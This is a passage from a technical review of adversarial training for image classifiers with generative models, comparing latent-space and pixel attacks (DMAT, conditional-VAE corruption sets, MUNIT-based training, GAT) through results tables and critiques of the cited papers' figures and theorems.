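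The model can reproduce the classifier from the line example. With means of 1 and 0.05 and variances of 1 and 0.01, the weights are 1 and 5. With $\Lambda=2$, pixel training multiplies the variances by 1.87 and 57.6. The weights fall to 0.54 and 0.09, and the distance from $(1,0)$ to the boundary grows from 0.196 to 0.99. Latent training with the same $\Lambda$ lowers only the first weight, to 0.54, so the distance shrinks from 0.196 to 0.11. The two budgets are in different units, so only the directions of these effects can be compared, not their sizes. In this model, latent training makes the classifier slightly easier to fool with pixel changes.

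The model makes two simplifications. Its loss measures how improbable an image is under the fitted distribution, not whether the classifier misclassifies it, and its budget limits the average change across images rather than the change to each one. Xiao and colleagues checked the prediction on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by comparing the variances of the adversarial images with those of the original data. As predicted, latent training increased the largest variances and pixel training increased the smallest.

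Another of their experiments fits the Gaussian model less well. They attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with $\ell_2$ pixel changes, restricted either to the 500 directions in which the data vary most or to the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% in the high-variance directions and 22% in the low-variance ones, compared with about 5% without a restriction. In the Gaussian model, the vulnerable directions are those with low variance. A deep network is evidently vulnerable in both, so leaving the data manifold only partly explains why pixel attacks work.

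### Letters, characters, clothing and faces

Stutz and colleagues tested whether accuracy and pixel robustness are separate by training classifiers with each method on between 250 and 40,000 images. Training on more images lowers the test error, so they could check whether robustness rises with accuracy for each method.

FONTS, a dataset of synthetic letters, provides the cleanest test because its manifold is known. According to the supplement by Stutz and colleagues, it has 112 random variants of each letter from A to J in each of 1,000 typefaces, for a total of 1.12 million images, of which 960,000 are for training. The variants range from 75% to 115% of the letter's original size and are rotated by up to 90 degrees in either direction.

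On these letters, training on latent attacks through the true generator lowered the test error below that of ordinary training. The gain was smaller with learned VAE-GANs, and it shrank from characters (EMNIST) to clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA). Stutz and colleagues plotted these errors but did not tabulate them, so the trend is clearer than the size of any one gain.

They also compared latent training with random image transformations and with the transformation search described earlier. This comparison helps interpret the FONTS result, because the latent numbers there are themselves the shift, shear, scale and rotation, so searching the true manifold means searching over transformations. The success of that search is good evidence for choosing realistic variations adversarially, but weaker evidence for learning those variations with a neural generator, a step that lost part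 of the gain.

For both ordinary and latent training, by contrast, the success rate of pixel attacks stayed roughly constant as the test error fell. Only standard adversarial training lowered the success rate substantially.

Stutz and colleagues repeated the comparison in several ways to make sure that it didn't depend on one attack or one network:

- With $\ell_2$ attacks, including one by Carlini and Wagner that works on the classifier's raw scores, success on the manifold still followed the test error closely. Success in pixel space didn't.
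- With small fully connected networks, the pixel attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time whatever the test error, except after standard adversarial training.
- Versions of ResNet and VGG, two widely used architectures, behaved in the same way on letters and clothing.
- With attacks made on a separate network and then transferred, the pattern was much fainter. On characters and clothing the success rate could drop from over 80% to under 10%, which leaves little variation to explain.

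Stutz and colleagues conclude that classifiers can in principle be both accurate and robust, because pixel robustness is not tied to test error. Their results support this only in part. Nearly all the classifiers in the flat part of the curves had almost no pixel robustness to begin with, so they don't show how accuracy changes once a network has a lot of it. The curves do establish that lowering test error by training on latent attacks does not increase pixel robustness.

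### Natural photographs and the combined method

Lin and colleagues made this comparison on OM-ImageNet, their dataset of photographs replaced by StyleGAN reconstructions. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on it for up to 20 epochs, using ordinary training, standard adversarial training, latent attacks of one or five steps, or pixel and latent attacks together, which they call Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT).

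Pixel perturbations were limited to 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm, and each latent number could change by up to 0.02. The figures below are from the September 2020 preprint. The supplement to the conference version reports the same accuracies under attack, so both versions appear to describe the same runs, although they name different latent spaces.

Accuracy on the 7,200 reconstructed test images was:

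| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Latent attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Standard adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent only, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent only, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| DMAT | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |
| TRADES | 69.88% | 46.06% | 8.92% |
| DMAT with TRADES | 73.17% | 42.57% | 26.82% |

The two methods that train against a single attack behave as the line example suggests. Five-step latent training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over ordinary training but gave the classifier no protection against PGD. Standard adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and helped only slightly against the latent attack.

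DMAT kept nearly all of the gain in clean accuracy and nearly all of the pixel robustness. It scored 4.7 points higher than standard adversarial training on clean images and 1.0 point lower under PGD. With 7,200 test images, chance could produce a one-point difference at this level. Lin and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all three of their pixel attacks (FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum). By that measure, DMAT scored 36.66% and standard adversarial training 38.80%, a gap of 2.1 points. All three attacks use the gradient of the same loss, so an AutoAttack run might change the gap again.

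The results with TRADES are harder to interpret. Adding the latent penalty raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 3.5. Plain TRADES with a weaker penalty than Lin and colleagues' $\beta=6$ might also reach 73% clean accuracy and 43% under PGD, without a generator. It would be unlikely to match the 26.8% accuracy under the latent attack, though, since neither method trained only on pixel changes exceeded 9% there.

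#### Which budget matters for what

In their supplement, Lin and colleagues vary the two training budgets of DMAT separately. Cutting the pixel budget from 4/255 to 1/255 produced the familiar tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, raising clean accuracy from 77.96% to 79.84% but lowering accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack from 51.4% to 32.3%.

Raising the latent budget from 0.005 to 0.02 involved no such trade-off, since it increased both clean accuracy, from 76.24% to 77.96%, and accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, from 43.9% to 51.4%. They tested no larger budgets, so it isn't clear where the benefit ends. They also left out accuracy under PGD for these runs because, they say, it depends on the training attack, but readers would need it to compare the budgets with standard adversarial training.

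A larger latent budget therefore helped, but the latent-only classifier trained with a single-step search had clean accuracy 2.7 points higher than the one trained with a longer search. The settings in the supplement may explain this. The one-step attack used a step of 0.005, a quarter of the budget. If it began from a random point, as the longer attack did, its starting offset averaged 0.01 per latent number, twice the size of its gradient step.

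The best clean accuracy in the experiment may thus have come from latent changes that were mostly random. If so, the gain came more from realistic variety in the training images than from the search for worst cases. Stutz and colleagues found that random latent changes had no benefit on letters and characters, which is evidence against this explanation. Lin and colleagues could have settled the question for photographs with one more run using only random changes.

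#### Attacks absent from training

All the classifiers were also tested on six attacks from Kang and colleagues' set, none of which had been used in training. Each attack runs for 200 optimisation steps. The fog and snow attacks search for the most damaging weather pattern, the elastic attack bends the image, and the Gabor attack overlays fine stripes. The JPEG attack alters the image's compressed form.

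| Training | Fog | Snow | Elastic | Gabor | JPEG | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Standard adversarial | 19.8% | 46.4% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 10.2% | 42.0% |
| Latent only, five steps | 22.4% | 28.4% | 48.7% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| DMAT | 31.8% | 51.2% | 56.1% | 51.6% | 14.3% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 18.1% | 47.6% | 53.3% | 54.3% | 14.1% | 46.4% |
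| DMAT with TRADES | 30.6% | 46.6% | 56.4% | 53.4% | 23.6% | 55.1% |

Latent-only training did about as well as standard adversarial training against fog and bending, which change an image smoothly over large areas. It failed almost completely against stripes, JPEG changes and $\ell_2$ noise, which rely on fine detail that StyleGAN's codes can't express. This is the clearest sign that the two kinds of training protect against different image changes.

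DMAT beat standard adversarial training on all six attacks, by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The gain was 12 points on fog but only about one on stripes. With TRADES, adding latent attacks made the model much more robust to fog, JPEG changes and $\ell_2$ noise but slightly less robust to snow and stripes.

The $\ell_2$ result is more surprising, because latent-only training gave almost no $\ell_2$ robustness, yet adding latent attacks to pixel attacks improved it by more than nine points. One possible explanation is that DMAT's classifier was more accurate, so an attack had to change its output more to cause an error. Another is that DMAT used more computation, which a comparison with longer pixel training would test.

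#### Real photographs

The results so far are for reconstructed images. Lin and colleagues then tested the same classifiers on the original photographs, which lie off StyleGAN's manifold. The last column gives the average over the six attacks not used in training.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.21% | 0.00% | 0.5% |
| Standard adversarial | 71.08% | 37.32% | 35.1% |
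| Latent only, one step | 79.15% | 0.19% | 14.6% |
| Latent only, five steps | 73.88% | 0.35% | 21.9% |
| DMAT | 74.72% | 34.63% | 41.3% |

DMAT keeps its full advantage against unfamiliar attacks, at 6.2 points. Its advantage in clean accuracy shrinks to 3.6 points, and its loss under PGD grows to 2.7 points. That loss is too large to attribute to the choice of test images, so the combination does reduce pixel robustness on real photographs.

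Standard adversarial training also beats ordinary training here by almost four points of clean accuracy, although it usually does worse. This is probably because the ordinary classifier relied on details found only in the reconstructions. The comparison does not include a classifier trained on the original photographs, so the 12-point lead of one-step latent training over ordinary training probably overstates its practical value. Its lead was 6 points when the test images were reconstructions, like the training images.

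### Handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with a conditional VAE

Xiao and colleagues ran the same four-way comparison with a much weaker generator, the conditional VAE described earlier. On MNIST they used 40 attack steps, a pixel budget of 0.3 and a latent radius of 1. On CIFAR-10 they used 10 steps, a pixel budget of 8/255 and a latent radius of 0.1.

| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD | Latent attack |
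|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, standard adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST, latent only | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST, both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-10, latent only | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

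The robustness results agree with those on OM-ImageNet. Latent and pixel adversarial training each protect against their own attack but hardly at all against the other, and training on both reduces pixel robustness only slightly. On both datasets, latent-only training made the network slightly less robust to PGD than ordinary training did, as the Gaussian model predicts. The gap was larger on MNIST under a single-step pixel attack, where accuracy was 47.4% with ordinary training and 20.6% with latent training. On OM-ImageNet the order was reversed, with 2.6% for ordinary training and 21.7% for five-step latent training, so the single-step results show no general pattern.

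The two studies' results differ on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, both the combined method and latent-only training had lower accuracy than standard adversarial training. On MNIST, all four methods were within 0.4 points of each other.

Xiao and colleagues add a third set of results under the heading "ImageNet", but these don't count as independent confirmation. They use Lin and colleagues' settings, and all but one of the figures the two papers share are identical to the second decimal place. The exception is the accuracy of five-step latent training under PGD, which Lin and colleagues give as 0.25% and Xiao and colleagues as 0.03%. This is probably a copying error, because 0.03% appears in Lin and colleagues' results for one-step training. New training runs would almost certainly have produced more differences, so the evidence for higher clean accuracy on ImageNet photographs comes from a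 single set of runs.

Xiao and colleagues also claim that latent attacks succeed more often than pixel attacks. For ordinary networks, their figures support this only on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 3.4% under the latent attack and 5.4% under PGD. On MNIST, the pixel attack lowered accuracy more. A latent radius of 0.1 and a pixel budget of 8/255 have no common scale, and a larger value of either could reverse the order. The comparison does support the narrower claim that standard adversarial training leaves a network vulnerable to latent attacks.

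### Why clean accuracy rises in some studies and falls in others

The studies with printed figures disagree even on whether latent-only training helps clean accuracy:

| Study and data | Generator | Ordinary | Latent only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, OM-ImageNet, five steps | StyleGAN | 74.7% | 78.1% | +3.4 |
| Yüksel and colleagues, 5% of SVHN | Normalising flow | 81.2% | 86.9% | +5.7 |
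| Xiao and colleagues, MNIST | Conditional VAE | 98.8% | 98.6% | −0.2 |
| Yüksel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | VAE-GAN | 95.2% | 94.2% | −1.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Conditional VAE | 91.8% | 78.9% | −12.9 |

The quality of the generator explains much of the pattern. Accuracy rose with StyleGAN and with a flow-based model, but fell on CIFAR-10 with two VAE-type generators, which blur such photographs. A classifier trained on blurred images learns not to rely on the fine detail that the test images contain.

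Blur alone may not explain why the two VAE-based results on CIFAR-10 differ by almost 12 points. The two studies' ordinary classifiers also differ by 3.4 points, so the training recipes were not the same. A method that removes sharp detail from most of its training images will do more harm than one that keeps real photographs in every batch.

Gains in accuracy also depend on how much room there is for improvement. An ordinary classifier gets only 1.2% of MNIST digits wrong, so no method can gain much there, and a difference of 0.2 points on 10,000 test digits could easily be chance. The largest gain in the table came from a training set cut to a twentieth of its size. When there are few real images, a generator can supply variations that the training set lacks. But the flow in that experiment had access to more images than the classifier did, an advantage unrelated to the search.

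Wrong labels are another possible source of harm. In the supplement to *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), training a classifier on examples made by the method of Song and colleagues lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on MNIST, 1.4 on SVHN and 1.1 on CelebA. Training on the paper's own generated examples raised it. Annotators found mislabelled digits among Song and colleagues' examples, so wrong labels are a plausible cause, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of poor image quality.

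The choice of baseline can also make a gain appear. Lin et al. compared their classifiers with an ordinary one trained on reconstructions, while Xiao et al. and Yüksel et al. compared theirs with ordinary ones trained on real images, which are harder to beat. No study has used both baselines with the same generator.

Standard adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more consistently. It lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on OM-ImageNet, 0.1 on MNIST and 11.1 on CIFAR-10. Among the results above, it did not lower accuracy only in the test on real photographs, where the ordinary classifier had trained on a different kind of image from those in the test.

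### Using the generator for extra images instead

A generator can help with pixel robustness more directly by producing extra labelled images for standard adversarial training, which runs its usual pixel attack on each one, with no latent search. In the line example, every generated image would still have a second pixel of zero, but the pixel attack would move it off the line, and the update would lower the weight of 5.

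The approach is also simpler to run, because the extra images need no inversion and no gradient through the generator. Even a slow diffusion sampler is practical, since it runs once per image before training begins. Training steps take as long as they would with real images. More varied images should also reduce robust overfitting.

Since 2023, the leading CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench have trained with pixel attacks on millions of images from diffusion models. They keep more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, and around 93% on clean images. Xiao and colleagues' combined method reached 49.8% at the same budget under ten-step PGD, a weaker test, and 79.2% on clean images. Much of the gap comes from the leading entries' far larger networks and longer training, so it doesn't measure the value of the latent search. An improvement over a small adversarially trained network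 is also little evidence of how a method compares with the best pixel robustness available.

A training procedure could use a generator both ways, running pixel attacks on a large set of generated images and adding latent attacks on some of them. The latent attacks would need no inversion, because the latent code of a generated image is already known. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues compared their combined method with standard adversarial training on extra samples from the same generator. DMAT's gains in clean accuracy could therefore come from the latent search or from the variety that any generated images would add.

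## Robustness to corruptions, lighting and other natural changes

Most of the generators described so far turn a latent code into a complete image. Others, such as Wong and Kolter's conditional VAE, take a photograph and a code and return a changed version of the photograph. The photograph determines what the picture shows, and the code selects the change. All codes within a radius $\eta$ then define the changes that the classifier should resist:

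$$S(x)=\{G(z,x):\|z\|_2\le\eta\}$$

Training searches this set for the image with the highest loss, using gradient ascent over the code as before.

This approach suits changes for which researchers have examples but no formula. Fog, for example, alters nearly every pixel by a large amount, so a pixel bound loose enough to allow it would also allow changes that erase the object.

### Learning a set of changes from pairs of images

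Wong and Kolter learn the set from pairs, each consisting of an image $x$ and a changed version $\tilde x$. Their conditional VAE has three networks:

- The encoder sees both images and outputs a normal distribution over codes that describe the change between them.
- The prior network sees only $x$ and outputs a normal distribution over the codes that are plausible for that image.
- The decoder takes $x$ and a code and tries to produce $\tilde x$. It later serves as the generator.

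Training minimizes the decoder's squared error and the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. The prior network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviations $\sigma(x)$, so any code can be written as $z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\odot u$. Wong and Kolter limit the length of $u$ to a chosen radius, which therefore measures distance from the prior's mean in standard deviations. They argue that their decoder avoids the usual blur of VAEs because it models the change to the image and not the whole image.

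They propose two conditions for a good set. First, it must contain the real changes, meaning that for each pair, some code within the radius gives an image within a chosen distance of $\tilde x$. Otherwise, training on worst cases could miss changes that occur in practice. Second, real changes must be likely under the set, meaning that when codes are drawn at random from the prior, truncated at the radius, the average probability density at $\tilde x$ exceeds a chosen threshold. This second condition justifies using random codes for data augmentation.

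Neither condition excludes unwanted changes. A generator that could turn any picture into any other would meet the first condition perfectly, but it would be useless for training because its pictures would no longer match their labels.

### What the first theorem guarantees

Wong and Kolter prove that a well-trained conditional VAE meets both conditions. For the first, let $e$ be the decoder's average squared error on $\tilde x$ when the codes come from the encoder, and let $K_i$ be twice the KL divergence in coordinate $i$ of the code. Choose $r$ so that a standard normal code has a length of at most $r$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Then at least one code satisfies

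$$\|u\|_2\le Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|G(z,x)-\tilde x\|_2^2\le\frac{e}{1-\alpha}.$$

The factor $B$ depends on the largest $K_i$ and equals 1 if they are all zero. In words, if training makes both the error and the KL divergence small, a code not far from the centre nearly reproduces the real change.

The proof uses the fact that a share $1-\alpha$ of the encoder's codes lies within $r$ of the encoder's mean, measured in the encoder's standard deviations. If all of these codes had errors above $e/(1-\alpha)$, the average error would exceed $e$, so at least one has an error of at most $e/(1-\alpha)$.

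The second step measures the distance of that code from the prior's centre. For normal distributions,

$$K_i=s_i^2-1-\log s_i^2+d_i^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the encoder's standard deviation divided by the prior's, and $d_i$ is the gap between their means in units of the prior's standard deviation. A small $K_i$ therefore keeps $s_i$ below $B$ and $d_i$ below $\sqrt{K_i}$. Converting to the prior's units stretches the distance $r$ by at most $B$, and the triangle inequality adds the gap between the means. The paper's appendix omits the factor of two in the definition of $K_i$, but the algebra only works with it, as in the main text.

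The guarantee is loose in practice. For the CIFAR-10 model described below, each code has about 500 numbers and the average KL divergence is 69.3. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, $r$ is about 22.4 and $B$ is at least 1.39, so the theorem guarantees a good code only within a radius of about 43. Wong and Kolter use a radius of 28, so the measured error is better evidence than the theorem that good codes exist within it. The best codes they found within that radius had a mean squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for random codes.

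A second theorem bounds the average error over random codes, but its constant grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and the radius. Neither theorem bounds the largest error in the set. Wong and Kolter show this with a function that has a single narrow spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide at its base, the function's average under a standard normal distribution is below 0.01. Random codes would almost never land on such a spike, but a search for high loss might find it.

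The approach also suits some changes better than others. On MNIST, where they knew the true set of changes, Wong and Kolter trained one model on rotated, rescaled and shifted digits. Its error was 0.54 with random codes and 0.11 with the best code they could find. For models trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise, the errors were 0.32 and about 0.26. A few numbers in a code can specify a rotation, but not random noise in 784 pixels. For the geometric changes, training on a single changed version of each digit gave about the same error as training on an unlimited supply.

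### Setting the radius from observed changes

A radius is hard to interpret by itself, so Wong and Kolter relate it to the real changes in the data. They record the length of the mean code that the encoder assigns to each change. They train with a radius of 28, the longest of these lengths on held-out images, and test with 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A radius of 3.9 therefore includes the mean codes of half the observed changes.

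Different corruptions need codes of different lengths. A radius of 5 covers all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression in the data, but leaves out fog, frost, snow, elastic bending and frosted-glass blur. A tester can therefore say which corruptions a given radius includes, which is hard to do in an ordinary GAN's latent space. But this coverage was measured only on observed codes. The ball also contains codes in directions that match no real change in the data, and an attack can use those too.

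### Results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at their highest severity, which gave 600,000 corrupted training images. Three more kinds appeared only in testing. Adversarial training took seven steps of length 5.6 within the full radius of 28, and the test attack took 50 steps within each smaller radius.

The table compares seven classifiers. The last two are published networks that are highly robust to pixel attacks. AugMix is a data augmentation method that applies random image transformations.

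| Training | Clean | Familiar corruptions | New corruptions | Attack, radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random codes | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst-case codes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
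| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 39.5% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| $\ell_2$ robust | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| $\ell_\infty$ robust | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

Training on the generator's images worked better than training on the corrupted images it had learned from. Even with random latent codes, training on generated images raised clean accuracy by 3.9 percentage points and accuracy on new corruptions by 4.6. The generator can blend corruptions and vary their strength, while the dataset has only one version of each corruption per image. Wong and Kolter tuned the learning rate for training on the corrupted images and reused it for the other methods, so tuning doesn't explain the advantage.

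The worst-case search added much less, changing accuracy on ordinary corruptions, familiar or new, by at most 0.3 points compared with random codes. It helped only under attack, with the benefit growing from 2.8 points at radius 3.9 to 12.2 points at radius 10.2.

The paper's text overstates the improvement under attack. It compares 66% for worst-case codes at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for training on corrupted images, but the paper's table gives 17.8% as the result for corrupted images at radius 10.2 and 37.2% as the result at 3.9. The gap at 3.9 is therefore about 29 points, not 48.

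The attack also favours the two methods that trained with the generator, because it searches that generator's codes. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the pixel-robust networks had a different purpose and were not trained on these corruptions. Their AugMix network also performed worse than its published version, a known problem with the public code. The three new corruptions are a fairer test because they don't pass through the generator. On these, training on worst-case codes still beats training on corrupted images by 4.9 points and the pixel-robust networks by at least seven.

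One result suggests the learned set contains more than the named corruptions. At every radius, both pixel-robust networks withstood the attack better than the network trained on those corruptions, although they did much worse on ordinary corrupted images. The attack may exploit fine patterns that resemble pixel noise, which the decoder could pass on or create. Attacking through a second generator, trained separately on the same pairs, would help test this.

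#### Certified robustness

Wong and Kolter also used randomised smoothing, which gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on an attack. The classifier labels many versions of an image made with random codes, and the majority label becomes the prediction. If the majority is large enough, no code within a certain radius can change the prediction. With the strongest noise they tried, they certified 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 but none at 10.2, and clean accuracy fell to 86.7%.

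The classifier smoothed with the weakest noise scored 92.5% on familiar corruptions, within 0.1 points of the best of the three smoothed classifiers and about two points better than worst-case training. Smoothing did worse on the new corruptions, at 84.2%. The guarantee covers only changes the generator can produce, so it does not apply to real fog that the generator cannot reproduce.

### Lighting changes

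Lighting is harder because no formula generates the examples. Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand indoor scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. No condition counts as the original, so they trained the conditional VAE on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper.

The radii are the 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the observed codes. The first column of results gives accuracy under the real lighting changes.

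| Training | Real lighting | Radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| All real lighting conditions | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random codes | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Worst-case codes | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Worst-case training did best under attack, scoring 35.4% at the largest radius against 27.1% for training on the real photographs. But on real lighting it did 3.5 points worse. Anyone who expects ordinary lighting changes and already has photographs of them would do better to train on those photographs.

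Random codes also did worse than real photographs here, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. Real shadows and reflections depend on the shape of the room, and the generator may not reproduce them accurately. The test set has only 30 scenes, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

At the full radius, the attack started to cast dark shadows that hid objects. A person couldn't name the material of a surface in complete darkness either, so some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. The images should be easier to judge at radius 7.35, but the advantage over real photographs is only 1.4 points there. Smoothing certified 12.4% of pixels at that radius.

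### Learning from unpaired images

It is hard to photograph the same traffic sign from the same position in both sunshine and snow. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) needs only a collection of sunny images and a separate collection of snowy ones. It uses MUNIT, which translates images from one collection into the style of the other. MUNIT separates an image's content from a code for its conditions, and is trained with a GAN discriminator to make the translated images resemble the second collection. In most of the experiments, the code consists of eight numbers, each between 0 and 1.

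They train classifiers in three ways, each with the unaltered image also in the loss:

1. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws several random codes and trains on all the resulting images.
2. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws several random codes and trains on the ones with the highest loss.
3. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) searches for the worst code by gradient ascent.

If the experiments followed the published pseudo-code, the second method, MRT, was close to random augmentation. The pseudo-code adds up the loss over a whole batch and keeps the set of draws with the highest total, instead of choosing the worst draw for each image. High and low losses within a batch largely cancel. With ten draws and normally distributed losses, choosing per batch of 64 would raise the average loss by only about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 1.5 when choosing per image.

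The next table gives accuracy on images from the second collection, which the generator was trained on without labels. GTSRB and CURE-TSR are collections of traffic sign images.

| Data and change | Ordinary | Standard adversarial | MDA (random) | MRT (worst draws) | MAT (gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brighter | 30.5% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, more contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
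| GTSRB, brighter | 40.3% | 34.7% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, more contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Learning the relevant change helped far more than pixel attacks did, but the gradient search was inconsistent. In these seven tests and nine others in which the generator was trained on a different dataset, MAT beat random codes only five times and tied once, and its accuracy was about 2.8 points lower on average. MRT and MDA never differed by more than 2.8 points, as one would expect if MRT's selection had little effect.

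This is partly because these tests measure average accuracy under a change, not accuracy on the worst version of it. Suppose a classifier fails only on the darkest 5% of lighting conditions. Fixing this would raise average accuracy by at most five points, but it could raise accuracy from zero to 100% under an attack that always finds those conditions. MAT's pseudo-code also starts every search from the same corner of the code space, so the classifier may have trained repeatedly on similar changes.

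#### Stronger, combined and transferred changes

Robey and colleagues also tested classifiers on changes more severe than any in the generator's training data. They trained the generator to turn clear traffic-sign images into images with corruption of severity 2, then tested classifiers at severities 3 to 5. At severity 5, MRT with ten draws was 70.1% accurate in haze, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training and 53.4% for standard adversarial training. In snow, it was 70.7% accurate, compared with 60.9% and 61.8%. The other two methods had a data advantage because they trained on labelled images of severity 2 and MRT did not.

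Two generators can also work in sequence, one for each change. Training with random codes passed through both generators raised accuracy from 13.6% to 49.9% on house numbers with increased brightness and reduced contrast, and from 53.3% to 58.3% on ImageNet photographs with added brightness and snow.

Robey and colleagues tested whether a learned change carries over to other objects by training generators on ten ImageNet classes and classifiers on 50 different ones. Compared with ordinary training, training with random codes raised accuracy on brightened photographs from 26.9% to 53.0%, and on snowy ones from 20.9% to 31.1%. AugMix did better on fog, scoring 29.1% against 24.6% for random codes. On snow, contrast and brightness, AugMix scored between 0.6% and 1.1%, which is worse than guessing among 50 classes. Something probably went wrong in those runs, so the comparison with ordinary training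 is more reliable.

All of these ImageNet results come from MDA, so they support learning natural changes with a generator but don't show whether searching for the worst ones helps.

### Generative Adversarial Training

The methods above need examples of the change that the classifier should resist. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) instead aims for robustness to unfamiliar changes by varying as many aspects of an image as possible. The method, GAT, uses StyleGAN and starts from random codes, so it needs no inversion. It changes both the style vectors and the noise maps, in groups of neighbouring layers, to cover aspects ranging from the layout of a room to fine texture. AdvMix, by comparison, changes only the fine styles.

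Each search takes sign-gradient steps towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, and stops as soon as the prediction is wrong. GAT discards any example that takes ten steps or more, rather than projecting onto a ball. With a step size of 0.004 for the styles, this limit keeps every style value within 0.04 of its start. Clean and adversarial images each make up half of the training data.

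The limit seems to keep the labels correct. The majority vote of three people matched the intended class for 99.2% of 4,800 adversarial images of scenes, cars and cats (98.7% for changed styles and 99.7% for changed noise). People also judged 70.8% of the style-based images to be real photographs, close to the 74.7% for StyleGAN's unaltered output.

For tasks that label every pixel, GAT uses SPADE, a generator that turns a map of labelled regions into a photograph. The search changes the internal scaling and shifting parameters through which SPADE applies the map. The map stays fixed, so the correct labels are known in advance, provided the generator still follows the map.

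Clean performance improved slightly everywhere:

| Task | Ordinary | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of scene (LSUN) | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Gender in portraits (CelebA-HQ) | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Pixel labelling | 67.9% | 69.1% |
| Object detection (average precision) | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Cats and cars, tested on ImageNet | 91.4% | 92.0% |

The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so gains of half a point could be partly chance. It also doesn't compare against training with the same number of unaltered StyleGAN images, so the gains may come from the additional data.

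The next table shows accuracy on scenes under attacks that GAT did not use in training. AdvProp trains on pixel attacks but normalises clean and adversarial images separately. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) limits changes to the image using a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a pixel norm.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Spatial bending | Recolouring | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
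| GAT | 89.5% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| Standard adversarial | 81.2% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| AdvProp | 89.4% | 57.6% | 6.0% | 38.5% | 3.5% |
| PAT | 72.4% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

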